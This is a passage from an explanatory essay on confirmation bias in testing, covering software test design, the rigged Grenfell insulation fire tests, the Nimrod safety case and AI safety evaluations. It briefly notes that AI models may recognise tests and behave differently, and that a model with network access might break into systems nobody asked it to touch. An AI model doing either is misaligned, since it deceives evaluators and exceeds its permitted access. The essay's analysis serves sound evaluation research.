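bias = share of the 18 covered − share of the 50 covered

A student who wrote nine tests that followed the specification and five that went beyond it would score 9/18 − 5/50 = 0.4. All 42 students scored above zero, but a student who wrote five of each would also do so, with a score of about 0.18. To score zero, a student would have to write almost three tests beyond the specification for every one that followed it.

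The number 50 is also somewhat arbitrary. The researchers first thought of 37 such tests, then added 13 that the students came up with. With the original list, the student with five of each would have scored 0.14. A longer list makes everyone look more biased, and the list of things a specification leaves out has no natural end. Sorting the tests also took judgement. Two researchers independently marked 108 of them, reached an agreement score of 66 percent after allowing for chance, and had to discuss the ones they disagreed on.

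Counting tests of each kind avoids the problem with the list, but it assumes that an even split is neutral. A good plan might contain hardly any tests outside the specification if the specification covers nearly everything, but it should probably contain mostly such tests if the specification is only two sentences long, like the one for the telephone field. The experiments show convincingly that people favour tests based on the specification, but not how much a sensible tester would favour them.

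### Time pressure

Testers often work against a deadline, and the Oulu experiment also examined whether time pressure made the bias worse. People in a trial run took 45 minutes on average. One group in the experiment had only 30 minutes and got reminders of the time left, first after 15 minutes and then every five. The group's median rating of the time pressure was 83 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 55 in the other group.

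Time pressure had no detectable effect on bias. The hurried group scored as slightly less biased, by about a third of a standard deviation. The students with twice as much time wrote 23 more tests in total, but 21 of these followed the specification.

In *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment three times and pooled the results with those from Oulu. This time they found that time pressure significantly increased the bias. Twelve practitioners whom Salman had interviewed earlier had also named time pressure as a major cause.

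The size of the first experiment may be part of the explanation. With 21 people in each group, it would have missed a real increase of half a standard deviation about half the time, so its finding of "no detectable effect" did not show that there was no effect.

But size probably isn't the whole explanation, because the Oulu result went the other way. If time pressure raised the bias by half a standard deviation everywhere, fewer than one experiment in 100 would give a result that far in the opposite direction. If the true increase were a fifth of a standard deviation, about one in 28 would. It seems more likely that the effect of time pressure varies from place to place. Salman and colleagues found that the results differed between sites, although none of the site characteristics they examined explained why. The pooled result is an average over these sites, so it's a reason to worry about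 deadlines in general but a poor guide to how much a particular deadline matters.

Extra time is also unlikely to solve the problem, given how the Oulu students used theirs. Salman and colleagues suggest using automated tests to cover the specification, so that people can spend their limited time testing what it omits.

### Whether the missing tests find more faults

Choosing tests the system is likely to pass matters less if tests beyond the specification rarely find anything. *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD* (Čaušević, Shukla and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with volunteer developers at Infosys, a large Indian software company. The researchers randomly assigned the developers to three groups. One used test-driven development, in which a programmer writes each test before the code that should pass it. The second added negative testing to this method, and the third wrote the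 code first.

Only 29 percent of the tests were negative, but they revealed 71 percent of the defects found. The average negative test therefore revealed about six times as many defects as the average positive one.

A later experiment had a similar result. In *TDDHQ*, Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark had 22 students write a program that calculates bowling scores, then ran everyone's tests on everyone's code. The 240 positive tests detected 355 defects, and the 211 negative tests detected 1,268, about four times as many per test.

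These figures may exaggerate the advantage. If five tests expose the same mistake, that mistake seems to count five times. When the specification doesn't cover a situation, it can also be unclear what counts as a mistake. Suppose one student's program shows an error message if somebody enters a roll of 11 pins, and another's ignores the roll. Either choice might be reasonable, but the second program would fail a test written for the first.

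A tester also can't assume that further negative tests would be as productive as the ones people already write, because developers probably think of the most obvious omissions first. In the student experiment, 47 percent of the tests were negative and their advantage was smaller than at Infosys, which fits this explanation but could have other causes. Positive tests are still worth keeping, since they revealed 29 percent of the defects at Infosys. But with an advantage of four to six times, negative tests could become much less productive and still be the better choice. When tests beyond the specification are scarce, a tester's next hour is probably better spent on another of them than on another test of what the specification already covers.

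Finding a technique that makes people write better tests has been harder. Half of the 22 students also used equivalence partitioning, which means dividing the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and testing each group. For the telephone field, the groups might be digits, letters, symbols and no input. These students' tests detected 18 percent more defects, but the difference was not statistically significant. The share of negative tests was 47 percent with or without the technique. The technique may have helped the students choose better examples, or the difference may be due to chance.

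### Language models as test designers

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, may also favor tests the system is likely to pass, because people wrote most of the text it was trained on and it is given the same incomplete specification as a human tester. It can still suggest dozens of tests in a minute, and it has no deadline or bonus to influence its choices.

Salman, Waseem and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM*, had ChatGPT 4.0 design functional tests and reported preliminary evidence that it favoured the specification too. They then designed a system of several cooperating AI agents that may reduce the bias, but they presented it as future work and didn't report a trial of it.

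One of the researchers, De Alwis (2025), also compared the model with people in *The comparison of confirmation bias between human software testers and ChatGPT*. The study used the human tests from Salman's earlier experiments and found no statistically significant difference in bias. This doesn't prove that the two are equally biased, just as the Oulu result didn't prove time pressure harmless. But it suggests that simply handing the specification to ChatGPT doesn't remove the bias.

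Asking for counterexamples may work better. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that eleven language models, given a task like Wason's, often proposed triples that would confirm their guess. With prompts such as one to consider counterexamples, they found the rule 56 percent of the time on average, up from 42 percent, which is a useful gain from a few extra words. The researchers also trained this habit into models and saw promising results on a different task. But a number puzzle is much simpler than a test plan, and the models got a reliable answer after every triple, which a tester working beyond the specification often can't.

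Someone also has to choose which of the model's suggestions to use. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) studied programming in general and found that developers often adopted suggestions that fitted what they already believed. Eight developers did this 77 times and later reversed 26 of those actions. A tester who is sure that the telephone field works might similarly ask a model for 20 tests and keep the 10 that look familiar.

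### Omissions in AI safety tests

AI safety tests have the same weakness on a larger scale, because people can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything. Suppose a company wants to show that its model won't help criminals break into computer networks, so it specifies that the model must refuse requests for help with breaking in. A tester writes 500 such requests in English, and the model refuses them all. By the rule of three, she can be fairly confident that it complies with fewer than 0.6 percent of requests like these.

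The words "like these" limit the claim to the kinds of request she tested. She may have tried five kinds of attack, but always in English, with no tools, and as an ordinary user who asks once. The company may plan to sell the model in ten languages, with four tool setups, to three types of user. That makes 5 × 10 × 4 × 3 = 600 combinations, and she has tested five of them. If she ran another 500 English requests of the same kind, she would learn more about those five combinations but nothing directly about the other 595.

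Any of these choices could hide a failure. The model may have learned to refuse mainly from English examples, or it may refuse a blunt request but help a patient expert who splits the job into harmless-looking steps. Tools can also make a very large difference, as they did in the GPT-4 Turbo test that Barnett and Thiergart describe.

The tester could cover far more than five combinations, even though she can't try all 600 and many of them will hardly ever occur. With these numbers, she could choose 50 combinations that include every pair of choices at least once, including every language with every set of tools. If she spread her 500 requests evenly over them, she could try each combination ten times. She would learn less about each one and could still miss a failure that needs a particular language, set of tools and type of user together. But she would have a good chance of finding a serious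 weakness in one language, or in one language with one set of tools.

Even the full 600 combinations would miss attacks that no user requested, because they all start with a user asking for help with one. A model with access to a company's computers might break into a network that nobody told it to touch, because doing so helped it finish an ordinary task. To test for this, the tester would have to give the model ordinary work, leave a way into the other network open and watch what it does.

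## Running a test so that failures do not appear

A test plan that covers every important condition can still lead to a false pass, depending on how people carry it out. Suppose a plan for a car's brakes calls for 300 stops on wet roads. The maker may send a car whose brakes his best mechanic adjusted that morning. The driver may pick a newly laid road and wait ten minutes between stops, so that the brakes never get hot. If the car fails, an engineer may change something and test it again. If the first 100 stops go well, a manager may end the test there to save money, although 100 clean stops are much weaker evidence than 300.

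Each choice may have an innocent reason, such as the new road being the nearest one or the plan not mentioning waiting times. But each makes a failure less likely to appear, and a buyer who reads "no failures" won't know about any of these choices. The American brake rules ban special preparation, which covers the mechanic's work. British fire tests of building insulation had a similar safeguard, as a result applied only to the exact wall on the test rig, but two manufacturers got round it for years.

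### The fire test

In June 2017 a fire spread rapidly over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed many people. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024) describes what the public inquiry learned about the materials. The flames spread mainly because the outer panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily, but the foam insulation behind them contributed. Most of that foam was RS5000, made by Celotex. The tower had little of Kingspan's competing board, K15, but the inquiry examined it too because Kingspan's methods had created the market that Celotex wanted to enter.

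Official guidance gave builders two main ways to insulate the outside of a building over 18 metres tall. They could use insulation of "limited combustibility", which ruled out these foams, or a complete wall system that had met the criteria in a large fire test called BS 8414. In this test, contractors build a wall on a rig, with its frame, insulation, fire barriers and outer panels, and the test house lights a fire against it. The wall fails if thermometers at a certain height show more than 600 °C within a set time, or if flames go over the top of the rig within half an hour.

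An outer panel that melts lets the fire reach the foam. In November 2013 Celotex's staff estimated that their foam had less than a 50 percent chance of passing behind aluminium composite panels, even with improved fire barriers, compared with 80 percent behind a more fire-resistant panel and 90 percent behind cement board. The employee who ran the project had told his manager that one option was to accept that the foam shouldn't go behind most panels, because "in the event of a fire it will burn".

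Celotex made the test easier to pass by picking the panel with an 80 percent chance of passing, but it could still have sold the foam honestly for use in the one wall design it tested.

### Fireproof strips at the thermometers

On 14 February 2014, staff at the Building Research Establishment (BRE) stopped the first test after 26 minutes, when flames went over the top of the rig. For the next attempt, Celotex replaced the 8 mm outer panels with 12 mm ones and narrowed the gaps between them. It also added strips of magnesium oxide board, which does not burn, by the thermometers that had to stay below 600 °C and at the top of the rig, where the board gave the fire barriers something firm to press against. Celotex covered the strips with 8 mm panels to keep the surface of the wall roughly even, and the wall passed on 2 May.

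The test wall had strips of extra fireproofing only where the test house took its readings, which nobody would do in a real wall. Moore-Bick and colleagues call the test "rigged" and conclude that Celotex's managers decided to sell the foam without mentioning the strips. The first set of slides for those managers listed the strips, but a second set, "for general business use", left out both the strips and the failed February test. Celotex had sold the foam for years as FR5000. In August 2014 it launched the foam as RS5000 and advertised it as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres, stating only in the small print that the result applied to a complete wall.

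The inquiry also concluded that the BRE officer in charge of both tests knew about the strips, though he denied it. The panels over the strips were red and formed a conspicuous band across the wall, and he had signed for those panels when they arrived. His head camera recorded him talking about "changing two things at the same time". The contractor who built the rig said that nobody had tried to hide anything from BRE, and the wall stood there for 17 days after the test. BRE's procedures required staff to compare each rig with its drawings, but Celotex didn't have new drawings made before the test and BRE didn't insist on any. The first draft of BRE's report didn't mention the strips, although one of its photographs showed them.

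There was no evidence that the officer gained personally. He may have thought that customers could test any wall they liked as long as the report described it, but that makes his later denial that he knew about the strips hard to explain. The inquiry blamed BRE for growing too close to its customers, and the chairman called BRE "complicit" in Celotex's strategy, as the NZ Herald reported.

In April 2018 Celotex commissioned a new test, this time of a wall as close as possible to the one described in BRE's report and Celotex's brochures, and the wall passed. The strips may therefore have been unnecessary, as the BRE officer apparently thought at the time. The 2014 result was still poor evidence, because fireproof strips at the thermometers would also have helped a bad wall pass. The 2018 result applied only to the wall tested, and at Grenfell the foam was behind aluminium composite panels,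 the type of cladding with which Celotex's staff had thought it least likely to pass.

### Testing one foam and selling another

Kingspan's K15 foam passed a test in May 2005 with cement board as the outer panel. The next year Kingspan changed the foam's chemistry and began to use a perforated foil facing. It kept using the 2005 result to sell the new foam and didn't tell buyers about the changes.

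| Date of test | Foam on the rig | Outer panels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | Old K15 | Cement board | Pass |
| December 2007 | New K15 | Aluminium | Fail |
| 9 April 2008 | New K15 | Rendered board | Fail |
| 24 April 2008 | New K15 | Aluminium | Fail |
| June 2008 | New K15 | Rendered board | Fail |
| January 2014 | K15, version uncertain | Laminate | Fail |
| March 2014 | Trial version | Laminate | Fail |
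| July 2014 | Another trial version | Terracotta tiles | Pass |

BRE stopped the December 2007 test early because the laboratory was in danger of catching fire. A member of Kingspan's technical staff described the test as a "raging inferno" and warned his managers that the new foam behaved very differently from the old one. The managers told the inquiry that BS 8414 tests a whole wall, so another part might have been to blame. That was possible, but Kingspan's marketing treated the 2005 pass as proof that K15 itself had "the ability to pass". No result could therefore count against the foam, because any failure could be attributed to another part of the wall.

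In May 2009 LABC, a body that represents local authority building inspectors, gave Kingspan a certificate that wrongly described K15 as a material of limited combustibility. LABC had received no fire test data. A senior manager at Kingspan then stopped the fire tests of K15 and decided to rely on the certificate "until we are challenged". Kingspan didn't resume BS 8414 tests until 2014, when other organisations were demanding evidence.

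By July 2014, six tests in a row had failed. The foam that finally passed had a different blowing agent (the gas that expands the foam) and a thicker foil with holes on only one side. Kingspan never sold this foam. The inquiry heard evidence that an employee had arranged for the "trial" labels to be removed from the boards before BRE saw them, and BRE's reports simply called the foam K15. Kingspan used the result to sell ordinary K15 until October 2020. No wall containing the K15 it had sold since 2006 was classified under the criteria until June 2015.

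Kingspan points out that it did not make the tower's outer panels, and says that K15 is safe when builders install it correctly in a wall system that complies with the regulations. This may be true, but it doesn't answer the inquiry's main charge, that Kingspan misled its customers. Moore-Bick and colleagues describe "deeply entrenched and persistent dishonesty" in pursuit of profit.

They judged other failings differently, accusing LABC and another certifying body, the British Board of Agrément, of "serious incompetence" for negotiating the wording of certificates with Kingspan and not asking for test data. It was also weak practice for BRE to leave its checklists unused and for Kingspan to start selling the new foam before finishing its fire tests, although continuing to sell it after four failures was much worse.

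Kingspan claimed a good rating, "Class 0", in a test of how surfaces react to fire, but it had tested only the product's foil, stuck to a backing that doesn't burn. Its managers argued that the guidance allowed this because it referred to the surface of a product. The inquiry called that reading "over-literal" and the claim false, and one Kingspan employee had called the practice "a bit of a cheat". This practice is harder to classify because someone who wanted to believe in the rating could probably have persuaded themselves that the test was fair.

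Makers ought to improve products that fail, so testing again after a failure isn't wrong in itself. A European fire test that the maker of Grenfell's outer panels used has a sensible rule for repeats. The result is the average of three specimens. If the average isn't good enough, the tester may burn two more, drop the best and worst of the five, and average the rest. But when Celotex tested how well its boards insulated, it took several measurements a day and kept the most favourable. It was doing this from 2009 at the latest, and an internal memo discussed how to stop an auditor from finding out.

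### Weak attempts to find dangerous abilities

An AI model passes a test for dangerous abilities if the testers can't get it to do something dangerous, such as break into a computer. The result therefore depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full abilities. Lazy testing makes a model look safer, whereas it makes a car's brakes look worse, because a brake maker has to show that the brakes can stop the car. A tester who expects a model to be harmless can get a pass without rigging the test, just by giving up a little early.

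*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes how its testers try to bring out what a model can do. They reword the instructions, adjust settings such as the one that controls how varied the answers are, give the model extra training on similar tasks and try to get round its safeguards. They also build scaffolds, software that lets a model use files or the internet, or that calls it repeatedly and processes its answers. The institute admitted that it was still far from being able to claim that its results came close to what a motivated attacker could achieve. Stronger methods can change the results a great deal, as happened when other researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo better tools.

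The number of attempts also affects whether a failure appears. If a model can complete a particular break-in one time in ten, a single try has a 10 percent chance of showing it, and ten independent tries have about a 65 percent chance. Fewer tries therefore favour the maker when one success is enough to fail the test, unlike in the brake test, where extra tries favoured the maker because one success was enough to pass.

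The institute can't test everything thoroughly, so it described a system with three levels. Light tests are automatic and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report. If they find something worrying, standard tests follow and take one to two weeks of manual work. The most intensive tests, in which experts try to make the model misbehave, can take several weeks. This is an efficient way to use experts, but a mistaken pass at the first level ends the investigation. Suppose light tests catch 60 percent of dangerous models, and thorough tests catch 95 percent of those they examine. If the thorough tests run only when light tests find a problem, the system catches 57 percent. The institute said it didn't yet know how far light tests could replace heavier ones.

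Models may also learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them, which can cause a false pass without any bias in the tester.

### How the set-up changes the score

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much test conditions affect safety scores. He gave the February 2026 versions of six leading AI models questions from four standard sets, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and needless refusals. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. One had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, another used several cooperating agents, and the third, called map-reduce, split each question among several "workers" and combined their answers. Gringras pre-registered the main experiment, recording the plan before seeing any results, and the grader scored 60,112 answers without knowing which set-up had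 produced them.

On average, two of the scaffolds made little difference. Each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14. Part of this drop may come from how map-reduce handled multiple-choice questions, of which there were many. When it split them up, it usually left the answer options out of what the workers saw. The workers answered an open question, and the final step then had to match their replies to the options.

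In a smaller experiment with five models, scores without the list of answers were 4.8 points higher on the bias questions and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on a test of general knowledge. One model could score 90 percent on the bias questions with the list and 99 percent without it. If the pass criterion were 95 percent and the test plan didn't specify the format, whoever ran the test could decide whether the model passed by choosing the format.

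Averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. So a company can't test its product with a scaffold known to be harsh and assume it will do at least as well with any other. It has to test the set-up it intends to sell. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the data were consistent with anything from 0 to 0.88. That range is too wide to support a decision about whether to release a model.

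The effect of the question format is less certain than that of map-reduce. A program picked out the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open ones, so the grading could explain part of the gap. Gringras also designed the question-format experiment after seeing the map-reduce result. He built the test software mostly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models he tested. The map-reduce result held up when he left that model out, but he wants an independent team to repeat the work with software built by a different model. None of the four sets measures a dangerous ability such as breaking into computers, so the size of the effect on such abilities could be quite different.

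### With or without safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block them. Testers have to decide whether to leave these safeguards on. Suppose a model without safeguards can solve 80 out of 100 tasks that involve breaking into computers. With them, it refuses 95 and solves 4 of the other 5. A report that gives only the score of 4 makes the model look incapable, even though someone who gets round the safeguards could use it to break into computers. The score of 80 alone doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

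In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed models from around 2024 and found that companies and outside evaluators often tested them either with safeguards or without, but rarely both ways. Google reported dangerous-ability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, even though it let customers retrain some versions in ways that could easily remove those safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude models but didn't report results for the safeguarded versions. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, models that were supposedly "without guardrails" still refused some requests. OpenAI reported results both with and without safeguards for its o1 model, which shows that doing so was possible. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, perhaps because they couldn't get access to the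 other versions.

Companies may have changed their practice since then. The argument for testing both states still seems right, because the two results lead to different decisions. If a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, a company might offer it as a restricted online service but shouldn't publish the files that would let anyone run and alter it. If a model will help with anything but isn't very capable, it may be safe to release, although the company should fix the refusals before building a stronger one.

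### Days instead of weeks

Evaluators also need enough time and access to use all these methods. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that safety testing had been shortened. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often had to share a single, rate-limited connection to the model.

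A cap on the rate of calls to a model can matter as much as a deadline. Suppose a tester wants to give a model 500 tasks, with ten attempts at each and 50 calls per attempt. At 20 calls a minute, those 250,000 calls take almost nine days. If she has only four days, she can make four attempts at each task, and her chance of seeing a break-in that works one time in ten falls from 65 to 34 percent. The AI Security Institute estimates that a few days are enough for little more than light tests.

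The evidence for shorter windows is fairly weak. Axios relied on testers it didn't name and didn't say how many had lost time or how much. Evaluators also have an interest in asking for more access. But Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, said on the record that they might not complain openly because companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Some evaluators want to start while a model is still in training, mainly because a model can do harm before its release, but an earlier start would also give them more time.

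### When time and money run out

A company could fairly reply that every test has to end somewhere. A tester who stops because the budget has run out isn't necessarily biased. Even Celotex's project leader hadn't expected to get a second fire test, because the first had cost so much. Some AI tests are expensive too. One evaluator told Axios that a harder test of hacking would require unpublished software weaknesses, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty of them would cost at least $1 million.

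More effort doesn't always produce a better test. Students in Oulu who had twice as long to design software tests mostly wrote more tests of what the specification already covered. The AI Security Institute warns that testers can overestimate a model if they tune their methods on the same tasks they use for the final score, so it uses separate tasks for each. It also tries to match the effort to the threat. Showing that amateurs can't misuse a model takes less elicitation than showing that a well-funded criminal group can't.

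Testers on a limited budget should still report in detail what they did, since writing it down costs very little compared with doing it. For a physical product, readers need to know exactly what was on the rig, who prepared it, how it differed from what is on sale and how earlier tests went. A buyer would have read Celotex's May result differently knowing that a similar wall had failed in February and that this one had fireproof strips at the thermometers.

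For an AI model, the report should give the version, the scaffold and tools, the format of the questions and how the testers scored them. It should also give the number of attempts per task, the hours of expert work, how long the testers had access and any caps on that access. If the testers left the safeguards on, the report should say how often the model refused. Some of this could help attackers, so Bowen and colleagues suggest giving such details to government bodies and publishing at least whether the model crossed a set threshold.

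Readers would also benefit from knowing whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. Suppose a model completes 5 percent of the break-in tasks after one day of work on the scaffold, 12 percent after three days and 20 percent after five. The testers were still making progress when they ran out of time, so a reader should expect a patient attacker to do better than 20 percent. If the score had stayed at 5 percent all week, it would be more reasonable to think the testers were close to the model's limit, although a better tool could still raise the score.

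## Reading doubtful results as a pass

Even a thorough test with a detailed report leaves results that somebody has to interpret. For example, a speed sensor may cut out halfway through a stop, a thermometer in a fire test may read 598 °C when the limit is 600, or an AI model may give half of a dangerous answer and then refuse to go on. People tend to accept such a result if it is welcome and search it for mistakes if it isn't. Edwards and Smith (1996) wrote that psychologists widely accept that people's earlier beliefs affect how closely they examine new information. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich wrote that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they don't.

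This is hard to object to at the time because each check can be honest. The tester who recalibrates her sensor after a failing stop of 71 metres may be right that it has drifted. But drift can also make a 71-metre stop read as a passing 69, and she never checks the sensor after a pass.

### Checking only the failures

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 brake designs, of which 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. The test is wrong one time in ten for both kinds. It therefore passes 810 safe designs and 10 unsafe ones, and fails 90 of each. The final verdicts depend on which of these results the testers re-examine.

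| What the testers re-examine | Safe designs passed | Unsafe designs passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 810 | 10 | 9 |
| Failures only, with no mistakes | 900 | 10 | 10 |
| Failures only, excusing one genuine failure in five | 900 | 28 | 3.6 |
| All results, missing one unsafe design in five | 900 | 20 | 5 |

Re-examining only the failures does a buyer no harm if the testers never make a mistake when they do it. Another 90 good designs pass, and a pass becomes slightly better evidence of safety. But if the testers wrongly explain away one in five genuine failures, the number of unsafe designs that pass nearly triples. Checking the passes equally carefully would catch 8 of the 10 unsafe designs that passed the first time, but it wouldn't correct the failures that the testers wrongly excused.

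Checking failures first makes sense if the aim is to correct as many mistakes as possible. Half of the 180 failures in this example are mistakes, compared with about 1 percent of the 820 passes, so checking a failure is about 40 times as likely to turn up a mistake. Some psychologists defend unequal scrutiny because a result that contradicts a lot of earlier evidence is more likely to be wrong. But a mistaken pass can kill someone, which is far worse than the retest that usually follows a mistaken failure. A tester who knows that half of all failures are mistakes will also find it easy to excuse a genuine failure.

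Re-examining all 820 passes may cost too much, and a random tenth of them would contain only about one of the ten unsafe designs. If mistakes are most common near the limit, she would do better to check the close results on both sides of it, giving a stop of 69.8 metres the same attention as one of 70.2.

### Waiting for a paper strip to turn green

Students in Ditto and Lopez's experiment were more eager to repeat a medical test when the result was bad. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes an account of how the test worked. Each student put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. The researchers told some students that green meant they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency, and told others it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour.

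Everyone saw the same result, but it was good news for one group and bad news for the other. The students hoping for green waited longer before accepting that it wouldn't appear.

They could do this without misreading the strip, because they decided when the test was over and waited longer when they didn't like the result so far. A technician testing a smoke alarm can easily do the same. If the alarm is still silent after 30 seconds, she gives it another 30, although she would never wait to see whether an alarm that sounded promptly stopped too soon.

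The experiment doesn't prove that the students' wishes were responsible, because most of them presumably felt healthy and so had some reason to doubt a bad result. But the effect on a safety test is similar either way, because an unwelcome result has more chances to change than a welcome one.

### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

The same habit can affect something as large as a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. On 2 September 2006, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

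The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In his executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during the refuelling and that a very hot air duct ignited it. The next most likely source was a leak from a fuel coupling. If the fuel did overflow, probably nothing on the aircraft had broken and the fire was caused by its design, which is the kind of danger a safety case is supposed to find.

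BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". One of them was H73, the risk of a fire caused by the hot duct. Haddon-Cave found that at meetings in 2004 BAE gave its customer the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately didn't disclose how much it had left open. QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable".

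He thought the whole process suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this will see a safety case as a way of writing down what they already know, and an open hazard as unfinished paperwork.

The Nimrod's thirty years of flying provided real evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than the figure suggests. The manufacturer fitted the hot duct in about 1969, extended the system with a cooling unit in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989. When work on the safety case began in 2001, the aircraft had been flying with all three for only about 12 years. Earlier flights provided little evidence about the danger of combining them. The air force had also started using the ageing aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s.

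The record contained warnings too. A hot duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, a guide to writing these documents for British military aircraft, lists some of the errors.

| What the safety case said | What was true |
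|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the compartment | The compartment had no such system |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |

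Simple arithmetic should have exposed the last error. At one leak per million hours, a fleet with 30 leaks a year would have to fly 30 million hours a year, which would require more than 3,400 aircraft flying continuously. Perhaps the figure was meant to apply to each coupling separately, but even with 300 couplings on every Nimrod, the fleet would have had to fly 100,000 hours a year, equivalent to about 11 aircraft flying continuously.

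All four errors made the aircraft look safer than it was. Ordinary carelessness would probably produce some errors in each direction, so this looks like unequal scrutiny. It isn't proof, because the manual focuses on errors connected with the fire, which were always likely to be reassuring. Still, somebody could have checked the first three by looking inside an aircraft or asking the people who flew it. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that none of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed.

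Confirmation bias explains only part of what went wrong. If BAE's managers deliberately hid the open hazards, they knew the work was incomplete, and a better attitude to evidence would not have stopped them. Bias better explains the conduct of the people who received the work, who believed the Nimrod was safe and so had little reason to read the reports or ask what had happened to the missing 40 percent.

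Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks, people would then have dealt with them, and XV230 would not have been lost. This judgement seems sound, although such judgements are easier to make after a crash, because H73 was already on the list of hazards and the reassuring claims about it were false and easy to check.

### Whether engineers should argue that a system is safe

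Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, thinks the trouble starts with the task engineers are given. If a company asks its engineers to argue that an aircraft is safe, they will look for evidence that it is, and they will usually find some. She would have them try to show that it is unsafe. They would start with the accidents that could happen, work out how the design, the crew and the organisation could allow them, and then change the design. On this view engineers should do most of this work before the design is final, because if they write the argument afterwards, they can only defend the design.

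Haddon-Cave agreed with much of the diagnosis. He said safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies", which argued that a platform was safe without examining what might make it unsafe. He had a similar worry about the diagrams many engineers use to set out the argument. These start from the claim that the system is safe and divide it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. An engineer who starts from that claim can end up looking for evidence to fit it.

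But he wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" to remind their writers to manage risk rather than assume safety. He also wanted the armed forces to write them, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, engineers at the University of York, suggested that a safety case should claim only that "the risks are controlled" and should say where more work is needed. According to the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations and rejected four, including the new name.

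Defenders of safety cases can point out that someone has to decide whether an aircraft may fly. A list of dangers doesn't settle that, because every aircraft has some. The person who decides needs an argument that the remaining dangers are small enough, and it is better to have that argument in writing, where others can attack it. The Military Aviation Authority says that to succeed, a safety case needs some people with the skills to build the argument and others with the skills to challenge it, and that organisations often overlook the second group.

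The Nimrod accident gives some support to both sides. Leveson wants engineers to search for hazards, but BAE's engineers had done that and found H73, the fatal one. Listing it was not enough, because nobody took the list seriously. Still, an engineer who had to show how the compartment could catch fire, rather than that the fire risk was acceptable, would have had more reason to check what would stop a fire, and would probably have found that nothing would. Changing the question would therefore probably have helped more than renaming the document, but only if the reader was willing to reject the answer.

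### Checking an answer after seeing it

The people who signed off the Nimrod's safety case already had someone else's conclusion when they began. Graders of AI models often do too, which is particularly awkward when the model knows more about the subject than they do. Researchers working on "scalable oversight" look for ways to check such a model's answers.

In an early experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people working alone, and better than the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. The encouraging results may therefore owe a lot to people answering the questions they knew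 and trusting the model on the rest, which only helps while people know things that the model doesn't. However, people may have had longer conversations about harder questions, so the reanalysis doesn't show that probing the model made anyone's answers worse.

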